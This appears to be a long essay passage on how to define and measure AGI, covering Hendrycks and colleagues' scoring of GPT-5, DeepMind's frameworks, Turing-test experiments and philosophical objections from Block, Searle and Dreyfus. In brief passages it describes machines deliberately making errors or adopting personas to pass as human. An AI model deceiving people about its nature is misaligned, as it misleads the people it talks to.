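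Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical or sensory abilities, including smell and touch, that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped from an earlier list of 16 in CHC theory. The exclusion seems right, since we wouldn't say that a paralysed professor has lost her general intelligence. But they don't exclude motor skills entirely, because they award one of the points for speed for moving a mouse pointer.

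### The case for copying the human list

The definition starts with human abilities partly because its authors thought that critics kept changing the criteria for AGI as machines met them, and that a fixed list would make this harder. Human beings are also "the only existing example of general intelligence", and psychologists have spent a century developing tests that separate one human ability from another.

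This separation matters to Hendrycks and colleagues because a model's strength in one ability can hide a weakness in another, which they call a "capability contortion". For example, a model that cannot form lasting memories may reread an entire project every time someone asks about it. This works for a while, but it takes a lot of computation and fails when the project takes weeks. They compare the mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest part, so they want to examine the parts one at a time.

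The argument from the only example supports treating a score of 100% as good evidence of AGI, because if well-educated adults have general intelligence, a system that matches them in everything has it too. It doesn't follow that a system with a lower score lacks general intelligence, since one example can't show which of its features are essential. Yet *A Definition of AGI* also takes GPT-5's score of 57% to show a substantial gap before AGI. To support that conclusion, it would need to show that every AGI must score 100%, or at least come close.

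They acknowledge several other limitations. The sample questions are in English and often about the United States. The knowledge tests cover only some subjects, and the list of abilities omits the bodily skills in Gardner's theory. A perfect score describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than a university degree requires. They accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that the total could mislead people, because a system could score 90% with no long-term memory, so they recommend publishing the ten separate scores as well.

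They also do not intend the score to predict which jobs AI will take. They use another term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Aguilera Briones points out that it remains unclear whether it is enough for a system to perform when asked. A model that answered every question but never started anything on its own could presumably score close to 100%, yet some people would hesitate to call it an AGI.

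### Is GPT-5's zero for memory out of date?

The scores are for GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only those two models in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model*, published in November 2026, still relied on their scores. GPT-6 Astra therefore has no official total to compare with Brockman's claim that AGI has arrived.

The newest models would probably score higher than GPT-5 on some of the tests. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, a one-point test in which the player sorts cards by an unstated rule that changes without warning. Hendrycks and colleagues relate this ability to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must discover the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments. The AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up and 99.9% in a set-up that preserved its earlier reasoning between requests.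 A model that can do this seems likely to pass the card-sorting test.

GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage is harder to update. The tester gives the system material such as a limerick, a film or instructions for signing off emails. After the equivalent of 48 hours or a week of other experiences, the tester opens a new session, switches off external tools and checks what the system remembers. ChatGPT could already save facts about its users when GPT-5 came out, but Hendrycks and colleagues still gave GPT-5 zero on all of these tests.

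Whether newer memory features would earn points depends partly on how the tester interprets the ban on external tools. An assistant that saves notes and rereads them at the start of each session could probably repeat a phone number or remember that its user likes the Oxford comma. If the notes count as an external tool, it would still get zero. The authors do not require memory to work as it does in people. They suggest that it could be an add-on module that keeps adjusting the model, but do not explain whether a file of notes would also qualify.

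Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expected GPT-5.4, an early 2026 model, to do better than GPT-5 when run inside software that gave it tools, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% in every domain. The consultancy Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, counts Astra as AGI by its own definition but also says that today's models do not adapt to a user's preferences over months. Neither source gives results from the memory test. The zero score is probably out of date if notes count, but no published evidence shows that a model has passed without notes.

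Khoja, who helped write the definition, thinks memory is the only domain that needs a breakthrough, perhaps one as large as the breakthrough behind the first reasoning models in 2024. He and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close the other gaps. For example, OpenAI's models rose from 43.8% on one test of spatial reasoning in May 2024 to 70.8% in August 2025, while humans average 88.9%. Models were still barely better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

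### What does 57% mean?

The total is an ordinary average. Other ways of combining GPT-5's ten scores give very different results.

| Way of combining the scores | Result for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Average of all ten domains | 57% |
| Average with memory storage and retrieval as one domain | 61% |
| Average without speed and memory storage (54 points out of 80) | 67.5% |
| Geometric mean | 0% |
| Lowest domain | 0% |

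The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of all ten scores, written as fractions (0.9, 1, 1, 0.7 and so on). A single score of zero makes the mean zero.

Someone could defend the 67.5% by arguing that a slow thinker can still be a good one, and that people with amnesia can still reason. Leaving out speed and long-term memory storage raises GPT-5's score by more than ten points, even though the model is the same.

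Hendrycks and colleagues have a sensible reason for weighting the domains equally. In people, reasoning tests predict performance on other mental tests well, which might justify giving reasoning extra weight. But the same may not be true of AI systems, so the researchers prefer not to take a position on which abilities matter most.

Equal weights are not neutral, however, because they depend on how someone divided the domains. Memory takes up three of the ten domains, so it is worth 30 points. Planning is worth one point, the same as thinking of words that rhyme. If Hendrycks and colleagues had used the CHC list from before 2018, which combined storage and retrieval, GPT-5 would have scored 61%. The change to the decathlon's conversion tables had a similar effect.

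Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averaging itself, because it allows excellent mathematics to make up for missing memory. He uses a family of averages that differ in how heavily they penalise weak domains. If *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the ten scores as fractions, each average is

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/*p*).

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest score as *p* becomes very negative. Fourati applies the formula for values of *p* from −1 to 1 and averages the results, which gives GPT-5 24%. He started from slightly different scores, with an ordinary average of 58%.

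A single zero would make many of these averages zero, so Fourati replaces it with one millionth. The choice of replacement greatly affects the result. With the scores in the table above, one millionth raises GPT-5's geometric mean from 0 to 15%, while one thousandth would give 31% and one hundredth 39%. Nobody has measured GPT-5's memory precisely enough to choose among these replacements. Fourati also points out that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, are closer to 24% than to 58%, since two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. But the percentage of puzzles solved and the percentage of human ability are different quantities, so their similarity is weak support for the 24% figure.

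Fourati is right that the ordinary average can hide a serious gap, but the stricter averages can exaggerate the importance of closing it. Suppose GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from zero to three out of ten, an improvement he also considers. The ordinary average would rise from 57% to 60%, while the plain geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54%. A gain of 3 points seems too small for a model that had just become able to remember anything, but a gain of 54 seems too large when its memory was still poor.

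The definition doesn't support using the ordinary average, the geometric mean or the lowest score to measure progress towards AGI. An AI either matches a well-educated adult or it doesn't, and "match or exceed" leaves open how to score one that matches in only some ways. The three rules agree at 100%. No domain can contribute more than ten points, so extra skill at mathematics can't make up for missing memory. A system therefore needs full marks in every domain to count as AGI, and below that level the average is only a convenient summary. Khoja and Hiscott describe GPT-5, which scored 57%, as roughly halfway to AGI, but the abilities it still lacks may be the hardest to develop.

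Khoja's 95% threshold is a partial compromise. A system can score 90% with a zero in memory, but to score 95% it must earn at least five of the ten points in every domain.

Requiring full marks in every domain is hard to defend if we apply the same rule to people. A deaf adult would lose most of the points for hearing. In 1953 surgeons removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and he could no longer form lasting memories of events. Hendrycks and colleagues are right to call such a loss a serious impairment, since Molaison needed care for the rest of his life, but his IQ was above average. If a person can lose hearing or the ability to form new memories and still have general intelligence, Hendrycks and colleagues need a further reason to require both in a machine. Publishing the ten scores avoids this problem for readers who only want to know what a model can do, but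 it doesn't help them decide whether the model is an AGI.

### Which parts of the system should take the test?

Critics have also objected to switching off tools. Hendrycks and colleagues treat web search as a way of hiding poor recall and forbid it when testing memory and whether a model invents facts, though they allow it for questions about current affairs. But they tested GPT-5 in a mode that lets it write out its reasoning before it answers, which also uses a strength, producing text, to make up for a weakness in logic. They give no rule for deciding which of these is a workaround and which is a real ability.

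They complain that some workarounds are inefficient and expensive, but training a large model is extremely expensive too. They argue more convincingly that rereading everything stops working when a task lasts for weeks. If so, testers could set tasks that long, leave the tools on and see whether the system fails.

In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the Tines are packs of dog-like animals that think together by exchanging sounds. A pack is about as intelligent as a person, but a single member is little more than an animal. Testing one member out of earshot of the others would reveal almost nothing about the pack. An AI system may similarly consist of a language model, a search engine and a store of notes, and a test with two of them switched off covers only part of the system.

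Whether to test an AI system with its notes should depend on what the tester wants to know. Someone deciding whether to give an assistant a month-long project should test it with its notes, while a researcher studying what a model has learned should take them away. A defender of testing without notes could fairly reply that psychologists don't let people bring notebooks to a memory test either. But everyone agrees that a notebook is not part of the person, and software has no physical boundary like skin to mark where the system ends.

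Another objection is that a test made for people may not measure the same ability in a machine. GPT-4 scored above 100 on an IQ test in 2023, which would make it more intelligent than the average person if the test measured the same thing in both. Using many tests partly addresses this, since GPT-4 scored only 27% on the full list of tests. Hendrycks and colleagues also reply that they use Raven's matrices to measure only how well a model finds rules, not its overall intelligence. They keep their own puzzles private and advise testers to reword questions in case a model has memorised the answers.

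These precautions help prevent cheating, but a new question can still measure the wrong thing. Both models received full marks for working memory in text, partly for repeating short lists they could still read. Three points are awarded for generating images and videos, which people can imagine but cannot directly produce. The paper acknowledges that this is not a direct equivalent of a human ability, but includes it as a sign of imagination.

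### DeepMind's use of percentiles

Researchers at DeepMind had already measured AI systems against people in *Levels of AGI* (2023), but without a fixed list of abilities. The framework rates performance and breadth on separate scales. On the performance scale, an "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th. A "superhuman" system does better than everyone. Skilled adults are those who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

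A general system's level depends on its performance on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. A system with a few serious gaps could therefore still be a competent AGI, which Hendrycks and colleagues' rule would not allow. However, nobody can judge whether a system performs well on "most" tasks without first deciding which tasks to count. Todd reports that a 2025 update of the framework still classed existing systems as emerging AGI, below the competent level.

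DeepMind has since proposed its own list of ten faculties in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The paper leaves speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware, but recommends that testers measure it separately.

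Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind criticise earlier tests, including Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking solid comparisons with people. Hendrycks and colleagues drew their pass marks from school exams, AI benchmarks and psychological tests, which different groups of people had taken. Burnell and colleagues would instead give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education. They would report the percentage of people a system outperforms in each faculty, without combining these into a total.

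Burnell and colleagues also prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and to give the people in the comparison the same tools. They recognise that, awkwardly, a model may then seem more intelligent whenever someone improves the software around it. Tools can also spoil a test, since a question about a historical event no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the web. Burnell and colleagues leave testers to settle this for each test.

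Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* found large gaps in the tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. It invited outsiders to enter a competition to design tests for five abilities. Google has so far published profiles only of imaginary systems, because many of the tests do not exist yet.

One of the imaginary systems scores above the human median in all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues describe it as matching at least half of the people in the sample. This is true for each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of people are above the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, one in eleven would be. A system could therefore fall short of this standard and still be below the median in no more faculties than most people.

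## Is human-level performance enough to show general intelligence?

DeepMind's levels and Hendrycks and colleagues' checklist both depend on the assumption that a system has general intelligence if it performs as well as people on enough tasks. Some philosophers reject this assumption. They think a system could say everything an intelligent person would say and still not be intelligent, because of how it produces its answers.

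### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. He wrote that if the answer depended on how people commonly use the word "think", an opinion poll could settle it, which he considered absurd. In the game, a man and a woman sit out of sight and type answers to an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version most researchers now use, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person.

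Turing made the players type to test their intellectual abilities separately from their physical ones. He saw no reason to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The interrogator can still ask about almost anything. In Turing's sample dialogue, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. The error may be a joke, since Turing later explains that a machine playing the game would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes so that the interrogator could not identify it by its accuracy.

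Turing admitted that a machine might lose the imitation game because it thought very differently from a person. He called this a strong objection, but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine played well. He therefore meant passing the test to be enough to show thought, though failing it would prove little.

Turing argued that we should accept a pass in the imitation game because we have nothing better to go on when judging each other. Nobody can check that another person thinks by becoming that person, so people follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Examiners use something like the game to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learned it by rote. Turing imagined asking the writer of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and being told that it wouldn't scan. He thought few people would dismiss a machine that could keep giving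 answers of this quality.

### What happened when a chatbot passed

In 1950, Turing predicted that in about 50 years a computer would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the results of 2025 tests of recent LLMs in the three-person game.

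The researchers recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and had up to five minutes to decide which was the person. Some models received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background information such as recent news. Others were also given the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that looks for keywords. If a user mentions their father, ELIZA may ask what else comes to mind when they think of him.

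| Machine | Time limit | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
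| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |

A score of 50% would mean that interrogators could not tell the machine from the person. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human significantly more often than they chose the real people. Turing's forecast set a much lower bar, which a machine meets by fooling interrogators 30% of the time. GPT-4.5 met it even without a persona, and ELIZA missed it by only seven points.

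ELIZA is not generally intelligent, so its score is a reason to doubt the test. Some interrogators chose it as the human because it did not behave as they expected an AI to, and one wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often explained their verdicts by a witness's writing style, but they were more likely to be right when they chose a witness because it did not know something that any AI would know.

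Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests how well a witness matches people's expectations of a human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen says the models won by making human-like mistakes, which he does not think is the kind of intelligence Turing had in mind. The persona made a large difference to GPT-4.5's score, although it is very unlikely to have improved the model's reasoning. Passing this form of the game is impressive acting but rather weak evidence of general intelligence.

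### The argument that AGI is already here

In February 2026 four academics at the same university argued in *Nature* that AGI had arrived, and they did not rely on the imitation game alone. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. (This Chen is the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, and his co-author Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing test.)

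Eddy Keming Chen and his co-authors first reject requirements for general intelligence that they consider mistaken. Erika Johnson, who wrote about their article for their university, lists four of them. General intelligence does not have to be perfect, since experts make mistakes in their own fields. It does not have to be universal, since nobody can do every cognitive task; for example, no human can control eight arms independently as an octopus does. It also does not have to share the structure of a human brain or exceed human ability. Chen thinks people often demand superintelligence when they mean to ask about general intelligence. He told Johnson that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

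They then sort the evidence into three tiers:

1. At the Turing-test level, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation.
2. At the expert level, it wins gold medals at academic olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about practical and creative matters.
3. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues claimed only that LLMs reach the first two tiers, and pointed out that very few people reach the third. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, announced seven months later, is a good candidate for the third tier.

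*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, quotes the main argument of Chen and colleagues. People infer one another's intelligence from conversation, behaviour and problem-solving, not by looking inside each other's heads, and no single test is decisive. Chen and colleagues think that the same standard should apply to machines, and that people usually credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than an olympiad medal.

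Inferring intelligence from performance is what philosophers call an inference to the best explanation. A detective who finds muddy footprints under a broken window infers a burglar, because a burglar would explain both. Similarly, intelligence would explain why someone can discuss a novel, repair a budget and prove a theorem. The argument has no fixed threshold, and Chen and colleagues accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. They think we can still recognise clear cases of intelligence, such as human beings, and of its absence, such as pocket calculators.

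Those who think human-level performance is enough answer several common objections by comparing machines with people. LLMs invent facts, but people also have false memories and state them confidently. LLMs need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. The chess comparison works if the only question is how well a system performs now. It works less well if general intelligence includes the ability to learn new skills, as it does in DeepMind's framework, because a system that needs a million examples will be of little use when only five exist.

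*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply on a philosopher's blog, objects that Chen and colleagues slip from general intelligence to AGI. This does no harm if AGI only means an AI system with general intelligence. It would matter under the definition in OpenAI's charter, because an LLM could be generally intelligent and still fail to outperform people at most paid work.

### A machine with every answer written down

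The best-known argument against judging intelligence by performance predates LLMs. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block set out to refute the view that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to anything anyone might say to it. He used "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than somebody else.

Ned Block imagined a machine that has to hold a typed conversation for an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, and a keyboard has a limited number of keys, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. A very large team of programmers records every conversation in which one side's contributions all make sense. To give the machine a consistent personality, they write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha might give.

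The machine then only has to search the list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second line. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one and types its fourth. It continues this way until the hour is up.

If the programmers have done their job, every reply will be sensible, whatever the interrogator says. But Block thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and wrote it down. Block extends the argument from conversation to all behaviour by supposing that a robot's senses, like a digital camera, distinguish only a limited number of inputs. Programmers could then list a suitable movement for every possible sequence of inputs.

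One could object that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent" by adding a condition about what happens inside. He replies with an example. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both. He does this by copying each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, so the grandmasters are playing each other. People who learn this stop regarding the games as evidence that Jones is a genius, and they do so without changing what they mean by the word.

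Block also denies that he is demanding a human-like mind. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose minds turn out to work quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent. His argument excludes only one way of producing behaviour. He does not think a machine's intelligence always belongs to its makers, either. If engineers gave a machine the means to learn and solve problems, the intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child and not to the parents.

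Not everyone shares Block's reaction. Vastola's book of best responses works in much the same way, and Vastola considers it intelligent. Anyone who defines general intelligence purely as competence has to agree. Block's chess story is a good reason not to define it that way, because ordinary judgements of intelligence seem to depend partly on where a performance comes from.

### Is it bias to ask how an answer was produced?

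Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, used the look-up table against Chen and colleagues in the discussion at Daily Nous. He thinks it refutes their definition immediately, since the table could do any task set through a keyboard. He also rejects the charge that people who judge humans and machines differently are biased. When a person gives a good answer, we know that it came from a human brain, and perhaps also that the person had no phone to consult. In his view, anyone looking for the best explanation should take this into account.

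Maudlin compares this with buying fruit. In a grocer's shop, he can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. A glance would no longer be enough if he knew that many people had been making imitation fruit and that he might be looking at some of it. He would be more willing to credit a silicon-based alien with intelligence than to credit a computer with it, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did, while a large team of engineers built the computer.

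The obvious reply is that nobody could build Block's table. Suppose an interrogator sends 30 messages in an hour and chooses each from only 1,000 possibilities. The table would need 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, branches, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Real interrogators have more than 1,000 choices. In Jones and Bergen's study, those who typed nonsense or struck keys at random were among the best at spotting the machine.

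Maudlin accepts that the table is impossibly large but thinks its size doesn't matter, because the example shows that good output and intelligence are different things. He is right that they are different. If Chen and colleagues offered human-level performance as a definition of general intelligence, the table would be a counterexample whatever its size. But they also offer performance as evidence, and evidence does not have to exclude every imaginable alternative. Muddy footprints under a window are good evidence of a burglar even though a film crew could have put them there.

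This second argument depends heavily on the size of the table. A system that fits into a data centre cannot have stored a reply to every possible conversation, so it must produce most of its replies in some other way. Maudlin says that LLMs show how small an unintelligent system with good output can be, but this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is what he needs to prove.

LLMs also differ from the table in the way that mattered most to Block. His machine gives only replies that a programmer thought of first, but nobody at OpenAI had the Navier–Stokes proof before the model found it. A memorised answer may be no better evidence of intelligence than Jones's chess, but testers can check for memorisation by setting new questions, just as they could expose Jones by making him play one grandmaster alone.

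Maudlin's fruit example suggests a better argument than his table example. Companies train LLMs on human writing, so we should expect them to sound like people whether or not they are intelligent, much as a hoverfly looks like a wasp but has no sting. Fluent conversation is therefore poor evidence of intelligence, which is a good reason to discount the first of Chen and colleagues' three tiers. Imitation explains the other two tiers less well, because sounding like a programmer or a mathematician does not make a program run or a proof valid.

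Alfredo Vannacci makes an objection similar to Maudlin's in *AI and the human mind* (2026), a letter to *Nature*. He says that Chen and colleagues treat people and LLMs as two black boxes, when only the human mind is one. Nobody fully understands how the mind produces behaviour, so intelligence is the best explanation available. But engineers trained LLMs to predict text, and he thinks that is enough to explain what they do. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM* ("Human intelligence and LLMs"), he adds that the models' complexity makes them hard to trace in detail but not mysterious in principle. On his view, to establish AGI, someone would have to show that the known mechanism could not fully account for a system's behaviour.

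Nothing could pass this test. People would still be intelligent if neuroscientists explained all human behaviour in terms of brain cells. Knowing that engineers trained a model to predict text also explains less than Vannacci suggests. We then know what the training rewarded, but not how the model gets a hard sum right, just as knowing that evolution favoured survival does not explain how people do algebra. Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers have built very capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. Turing wanted to allow for machines whose makers could not satisfactorily describe how they worked. He also noticed that people tend to find a machine's method "really rather base" once they learn it.

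### The Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program can never by itself produce understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. The rules tell him which characters to copy out and pass back, based only on the shapes of the characters he receives. The people outside receive excellent answers in Chinese, but Searle understands none of them. A computer running a program also only manipulates symbols according to rules, so he concluded that the program would not give it understanding either.

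The main objection, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the system. The whole room may understand Chinese even though Searle does not, just as a person can understand English though no single brain cell does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he would still not know what the characters meant. Defenders of the reply say that his memorised rules would amount to a second mind, whose knowledge of Chinese he could not use when speaking English. It is unwise to rely heavily on intuitions about this case, because the second mind and a man memorising enough rules to discuss anything in Chinese are both strange ideas.

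Searle's conclusion is broader than Block's because it covers every program, including those that learn. But it is about understanding, and he accepted that the room gives the right answers. His argument matters to anyone who counts understanding as part of general intelligence. If general intelligence is competence across a wide range of tasks, the room may have it whether or not anything in it understands Chinese. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by setting a low standard, under which a system has a model of the world if it can predict what would happen in different circumstances. The philosopher Ali Hasan points out that they do not explain why Searle would be wrong to ask for more.

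### Does intelligence need a body and a situation?

A different tradition of criticism starts from how people deal with things in everyday life. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger argued in *Being and Time* (1927) that we normally encounter the world by being involved in it, rather than as a collection of facts that we then interpret. A carpenter at work uses a hammer to drive in a nail, in order to fix a roof and keep somebody dry, and is hardly aware of the hammer's weight and shape. Heidegger called our situation "thrownness", because we find ourselves in a world that already has a language, customs and concerns we did not choose.

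Like Ryle, the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that skilled action does not come from consulting instructions, and he turned this into a criticism of AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Researchers at the time were trying to write down common sense as facts and rules, a task Dreyfus thought would never end. To know what a chair is, someone has to know about sitting, and so about getting tired, how knees bend, and what people do at tables and desks. Any list of these facts would need further rules about which of them mattered at a given moment. People rarely need such rules because their bodies and purposes make what matters in a situation stand out to them.

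Dreyfus was largely right about the AI of his day, which failed in much the way he predicted. LLMs are harder to explain on his view, since nobody wrote their common sense down as rules. An LLM can identify a bar stool as a bad choice for someone with a broken hip, even though it doesn't have a body. A follower of Dreyfus could reply that this knowledge comes from the writing of people who do. That is probably true, but people also learn most of what they know about the Moon from others. If knowledge learned from others lets a system pick out what matters in new situations, having a body seems to be only one way of getting common sense.

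Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, revived Heidegger's idea of thrownness at a Harvard panel in September 2026. According to *Is there a philosopher in the house?* (Boles, 2026), he said that thrownness and putting that experience into words are uniquely human, and that thrownness makes people adaptable. The other panellist, Jackson Kernion of Anthropic, doubted that the human mind differs in kind from a monkey's or a reptile's, but he thought that AI would need a longer memory before it could outmatch us. He said that he brings his accumulated experience to every moment of his life, while LLMs are "born anew in every context window", the stretch of text a model can work with at one time. He then joked that a human life might be one long context window.

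Kernion's point is easier to test than Archer's. A system that kept its experiences and learned from them would come closer to having a situation of its own, even without a body. Heidegger would probably have wanted more, since the carpenter remembers the roof and also cares whether it leaks. But it is unclear what a system would be unable to do if it didn't care.

Chen and colleagues think requiring a body for intelligence is an anthropocentric bias that people apply only to AI. They argue that people would attribute intelligence to a disembodied alien that talked to us by radio, or to a brain kept alive in a vat. They also cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who for much of his life communicated almost entirely through text and a speech synthesiser without becoming any less intelligent.

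Will Conner, another contributor to the discussion at Daily Nous, found these replies hasty. Hawking always had a body, and he chose his own goals. Conner also doubts that any serious expert requires a human body, since many of them consider some molluscs intelligent. The better version of the requirement is that a generally intelligent system must receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it.

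Hawking's case shows that someone can lose nearly all movement and remain highly intelligent, but not that he could have become intelligent without ever having moved. He walked and played like other children and fell ill only as a young man. The alien is a better example for Chen and colleagues, since we can suppose that it never had a body. If people would still call it intelligent, having a body is not part of what the word means, though minds might still need one to develop. Conner's version of the requirement is fair, but a coding agent that repairs its own faulty programs meets at least part of it, since its surroundings are the computer it works on.

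Conner also thinks it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals and pursuing them when circumstances change. Chen and colleagues reply that the Oracle of Delphi would still be intelligent if it answered every question correctly but spoke only when asked. That seems right, but Conner could say it is less clear that the oracle would have general intelligence. Running a household for a year involves noticing problems nobody has asked about, and an oracle that waited for questions would be bad at it. Whether that disqualifies the oracle depends on whether noticing problems is one of the tasks on the list.

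Daniel Story, also writing at Daily Nous, noticed an inconsistency in how Chen and colleagues draw up that list. They define AGI anthropocentrically, as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Yet they call critics anthropocentric for pointing out that some of those tasks involve moving a body. Story argues that, by their definition, the alien on the radio might be intelligent without having AGI.

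Chen and colleagues could answer that moving a body is not a cognitive task, or that "almost all" allows a few exceptions. Either answer would deal with the case of Hawking, but both leave open who decides which human tasks count. It would be better to say that matching human performance is one way to show general intelligence, not the definition of it. A system that did nearly everything people do would then qualify, and an alien with quite different strengths might qualify on other evidence. This would remove the inconsistency, but Chen and colleagues would have to admit that they have not yet said what general intelligence is.

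### Different processes behind the same answers

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to describe how LLMs differ from people. It divides human judgement into seven stages and compares each with what an LLM does.

| Stage | In a person | In an LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in information | Senses and social signals | A text prompt |
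| Making sense of it | Recognising objects, people and intentions | Cutting text into short pieces |
| Prior knowledge | Memories, intuitions and concepts | Statistical patterns |
| Motivation | Emotions and goals | Statistical inference |
| Reasoning | Weighing and combining information | Combining the text in the prompt |
| Self-monitoring | Noticing doubt and error | Forced confidence and invented facts |
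| Values | Judging what matters | Predicting what is probable |

An LLM, in their account, takes a random walk through language. At each step it gives every possible next word (or piece of a word) a probability based on the text so far, then picks one. The procedure doesn't distinguish true continuations from false ones. They conclude that larger models become more fluent without coming any closer to knowledge, and they call the result "epistemia", in which plausible answers replace ones that somebody has checked.

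The comparison in the table is not quite fair, because it describes people by what they achieve and LLMs mostly by the machinery they use. If the human column said "brain cells firing" in every row, people would not seem to know anything either. The random walk description has the same problem, because one could also describe a person typing an email as choosing each word with some probability given the words before. That description leaves out how the probabilities arise, and a model that works out a sum before giving a high probability to the right answer is doing more than continuing a familiar phrase. In one of the paper's examples, an LLM reading a transcript may misread a threat that a person would recognise from the speaker's voice and face, but a person who had only the transcript would not have those clues either.

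Two of the same authors, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, joined Gary Marcus in a short reply to Chen and colleagues in *Nature*. Marcus's newsletter has a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. In it, the three argue that general intelligence requires flexible and reliable performance in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and colleagues confuse it with good scores. They recall a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them. The pigeons could do the same with photographs they had not seen before, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly about anything else.

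The pigeon example is a good reason not to draw large conclusions from one task. But Chen and colleagues rely on a very wide range of tasks, and we should judge a pigeon differently if it could also write programs and explain the photographs. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also support their account of what AGI originally meant with Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's well-known definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition is based on performance, so it fits poorly with their complaint that Chen and colleagues neglect the processes behind behaviour.

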